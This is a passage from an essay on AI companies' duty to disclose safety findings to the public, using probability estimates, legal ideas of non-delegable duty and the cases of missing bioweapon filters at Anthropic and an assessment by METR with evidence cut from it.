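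People can suspend judgement about the size of a risk and still take it seriously. If ten inspectors disagree about whether the factory's tank might explode, the town has a good reason to ask for precautions, so the people at risk should hear about the disagreement. If a company publishes its own estimate that the risk is low but leaves out that competent outsiders disagree, it has withheld something important, even if its estimate is correct.

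Laypeople can also misjudge experts when a consensus exists. Anderson describes an experiment that showed people the photographs and impressive qualifications of supposed climate experts. When an expert called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered the expert trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same expert called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. Anderson suggests better reporting and more discussion between people who disagree, but admits her remedies are speculative.

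### Information that people can assess

More openness does not necessarily make it easier to decide whom to trust. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher O'Neill argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. In the next lecture, she denied that informed consent, such as a patient's agreement to an operation, is the basis of trust. Patients must trust someone before they can assess what they are told.

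This suggests that an AI company should consider what a layperson could do with a piece of information. "The risk remains low" is easy to read, but most people have no way to assess it. They can do more with this statement: "Our filters were off for eleven months on platforms that 50,000 people could use. An outside evaluator has checked the repair, and we did not pay for the check." (The evaluator is invented.) Readers can ask why the filters were off for eleven months, look up the evaluator, and notice if it happens again. They still have to trust someone, but they have some idea whom they are trusting and for what.

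### How a warning gets lost

The numbers in this example are invented. A company discloses a serious finding in the middle of a long report. There is a 0.9 chance that a competent outsider reads it. If that happens, there is a 0.5 chance that the press reports it accurately. If the press does so, someone at risk has a 0.3 chance of noticing the report. And if she notices it, there is a 0.2 chance that she can use it to make herself safer. The chance that the disclosure protects her is:

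0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.027

This is less than 3 percent, even though an expert almost certainly read the finding. Better experts would hardly help, since raising the first number to 1 would bring the result to only 3 percent. A company that defends itself by citing how many experts read its reports is addressing only the step that already works.

Now suppose the company also sends the finding to a regulator that can order a repair. The regulator has the same 0.9 chance of reading it, a 0.6 chance of recognising the problem and ordering a repair, and a 0.8 chance that the repair works:

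0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432

The person at risk is now 16 times as likely to be protected, mainly because she does not have to notice or do anything. If the regulator can only recommend the repair, and the company has a 0.3 chance of agreeing, her chance of being protected falls to about 0.13. That is still much better than 0.027, which is a good reason to inform an institute without legal powers, but she remains unprotected about seven times out of eight.

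The first calculation understates what the press can achieve because it counts only what each person can do alone, and people at risk from AI mostly have to act together. If 30 percent of the public notice a story, they may persuade legislators to protect the other 70 percent as well.

Multiplying average chances also assumes that they vary independently across findings, which they probably do not. Suppose half of all findings are dramatic, with a 0.9 chance of accurate reporting and a 0.5 chance that a person at risk notices. The other half are dull, and both chances are 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but a dramatic finding now has a 0.081 chance of protecting someone, 45 times the 0.0018 chance for a dull one. The average over all findings is about 0.041, so the original estimate of 0.027 would be too low for findings in general and much too high for dull ones, such as the missing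 bioweapon filters.

### What it takes to discharge the duty

If a company meets its duty to disclose only when someone protects the people at risk, publishing a report and hoping the press will explain it is usually not enough. Informing a regulator with real powers may be enough, but the company must still find out whether the regulator acted.

If the duty requires only reasonable steps, the burden of each step matters. Putting a serious finding on the first page in plain words is almost no burden, so a company that fails to do it when the possible harm is great has not acted reasonably.

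If the company hands over the task of warning the public, it needs someone who has agreed to do it. That could be a regulator with a legal duty to the public or an evaluator under contract to warn people, but METR would not qualify on its present terms.

The legal concept of a non-delegable duty is also useful here. Despite the name, a person with such a duty may hire someone else to do the work, but is still responsible if the contractor does it carelessly. Courts in common-law countries have applied this idea to employers, who must provide a safe workplace, and to people who hire contractors for unusually dangerous activities. The duty is to make sure that someone takes proper care, which is more demanding than choosing a contractor carefully but less demanding than guaranteeing that no accident will happen.

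There are good reasons to think of an AI company's moral duty to disclose in this way. The company creates the risk, holds the evidence and often picks the expert, while the people exposed to the risk have no say in any of this. If the expert carelessly fails to warn them, it seems wrong for the company to answer that warning them was the expert's job.

A company responsible for an evaluator's mistakes would want to supervise the evaluator closely, which would damage the independence that makes the evaluator useful. The company should therefore be responsible for making sure the public gets an adequate warning, but not for the evaluator's opinions. If the evaluator doesn't give an adequate warning, the company can.

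Even a perfect warning would not meet every duty to the public. An article on The Living Library describes how banks hid incomprehensible clauses in prospectuses and, when the securities collapsed, argued in court that they had disclosed what the law required. Ben-Shahar told its author that disclosure provides a "safe harbor" for such practices. An AI company could misuse its experts in the same way. If the factory owner tells the whole town that the tank is likely to explode, that meets the duty to disclose, but the owner still has to empty the tank.

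### A middle position

A company could reasonably rely on experts to read the long documents, test its claims and explain the results, but it would still have obligations of its own. It must give the experts the evidence they need and let them publish their conclusions and say what the company refused to show them. It must also check whether its most serious findings have reached the people who need them. If they have not, it must tell those people itself or remove the danger.

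The missing bioweapon filters are a good test of the middle position. Under that position, Anthropic should have checked the news coverage and, once it saw that most stories led with something else, published a short notice of its own. The company also thought other similar failures more likely, so the finding was partly about a danger that might still exist. This weakens the objection that a notice was unnecessary because the gap had closed and staff had found no clearly concerning misuse.

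METR's November assessment is a test case for the requirement of freedom because Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from it. Until someone independent reviews the cuts, Anthropic can fairly say that METR agreed with a conclusion, but it should not suggest that the public can examine the reasons for it.

A company can find out a fair amount about whether its message has reached the public. It could ask twenty people outside the field to read the main news stories about a report and explain what went wrong at the company. If hardly any of them mention the most serious finding, the message has not reached the public. Requiring most of the public to know about the finding would be unreasonable, since most people miss most news. A more practical standard is that someone able to act for the people at risk has understood the finding, and that anyone who looks for it can find a short, accurate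 explanation.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about attention is a harder objection. If every company sent a notice whenever reporters missed something, people would soon ignore all the notices. Notices should therefore be rare and limited to findings that change the estimated danger to people outside the company. A company would be tempted to decide that very few findings qualify and to make the notices reassuring. An evaluator could instead choose the findings and check the wording.

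Sometimes the company cannot safely publish a finding, for instance because doing so would show criminals how to defeat a filter. The company should then tell a regulator that has the power to act. If no regulator has that power, the company must repair the filter or withdraw the model itself.

The middle position also leaves people with less control than a patient, who can refuse a drug. A clearer warning about an AI model cannot give people that choice, but it can help them argue with those who have it.
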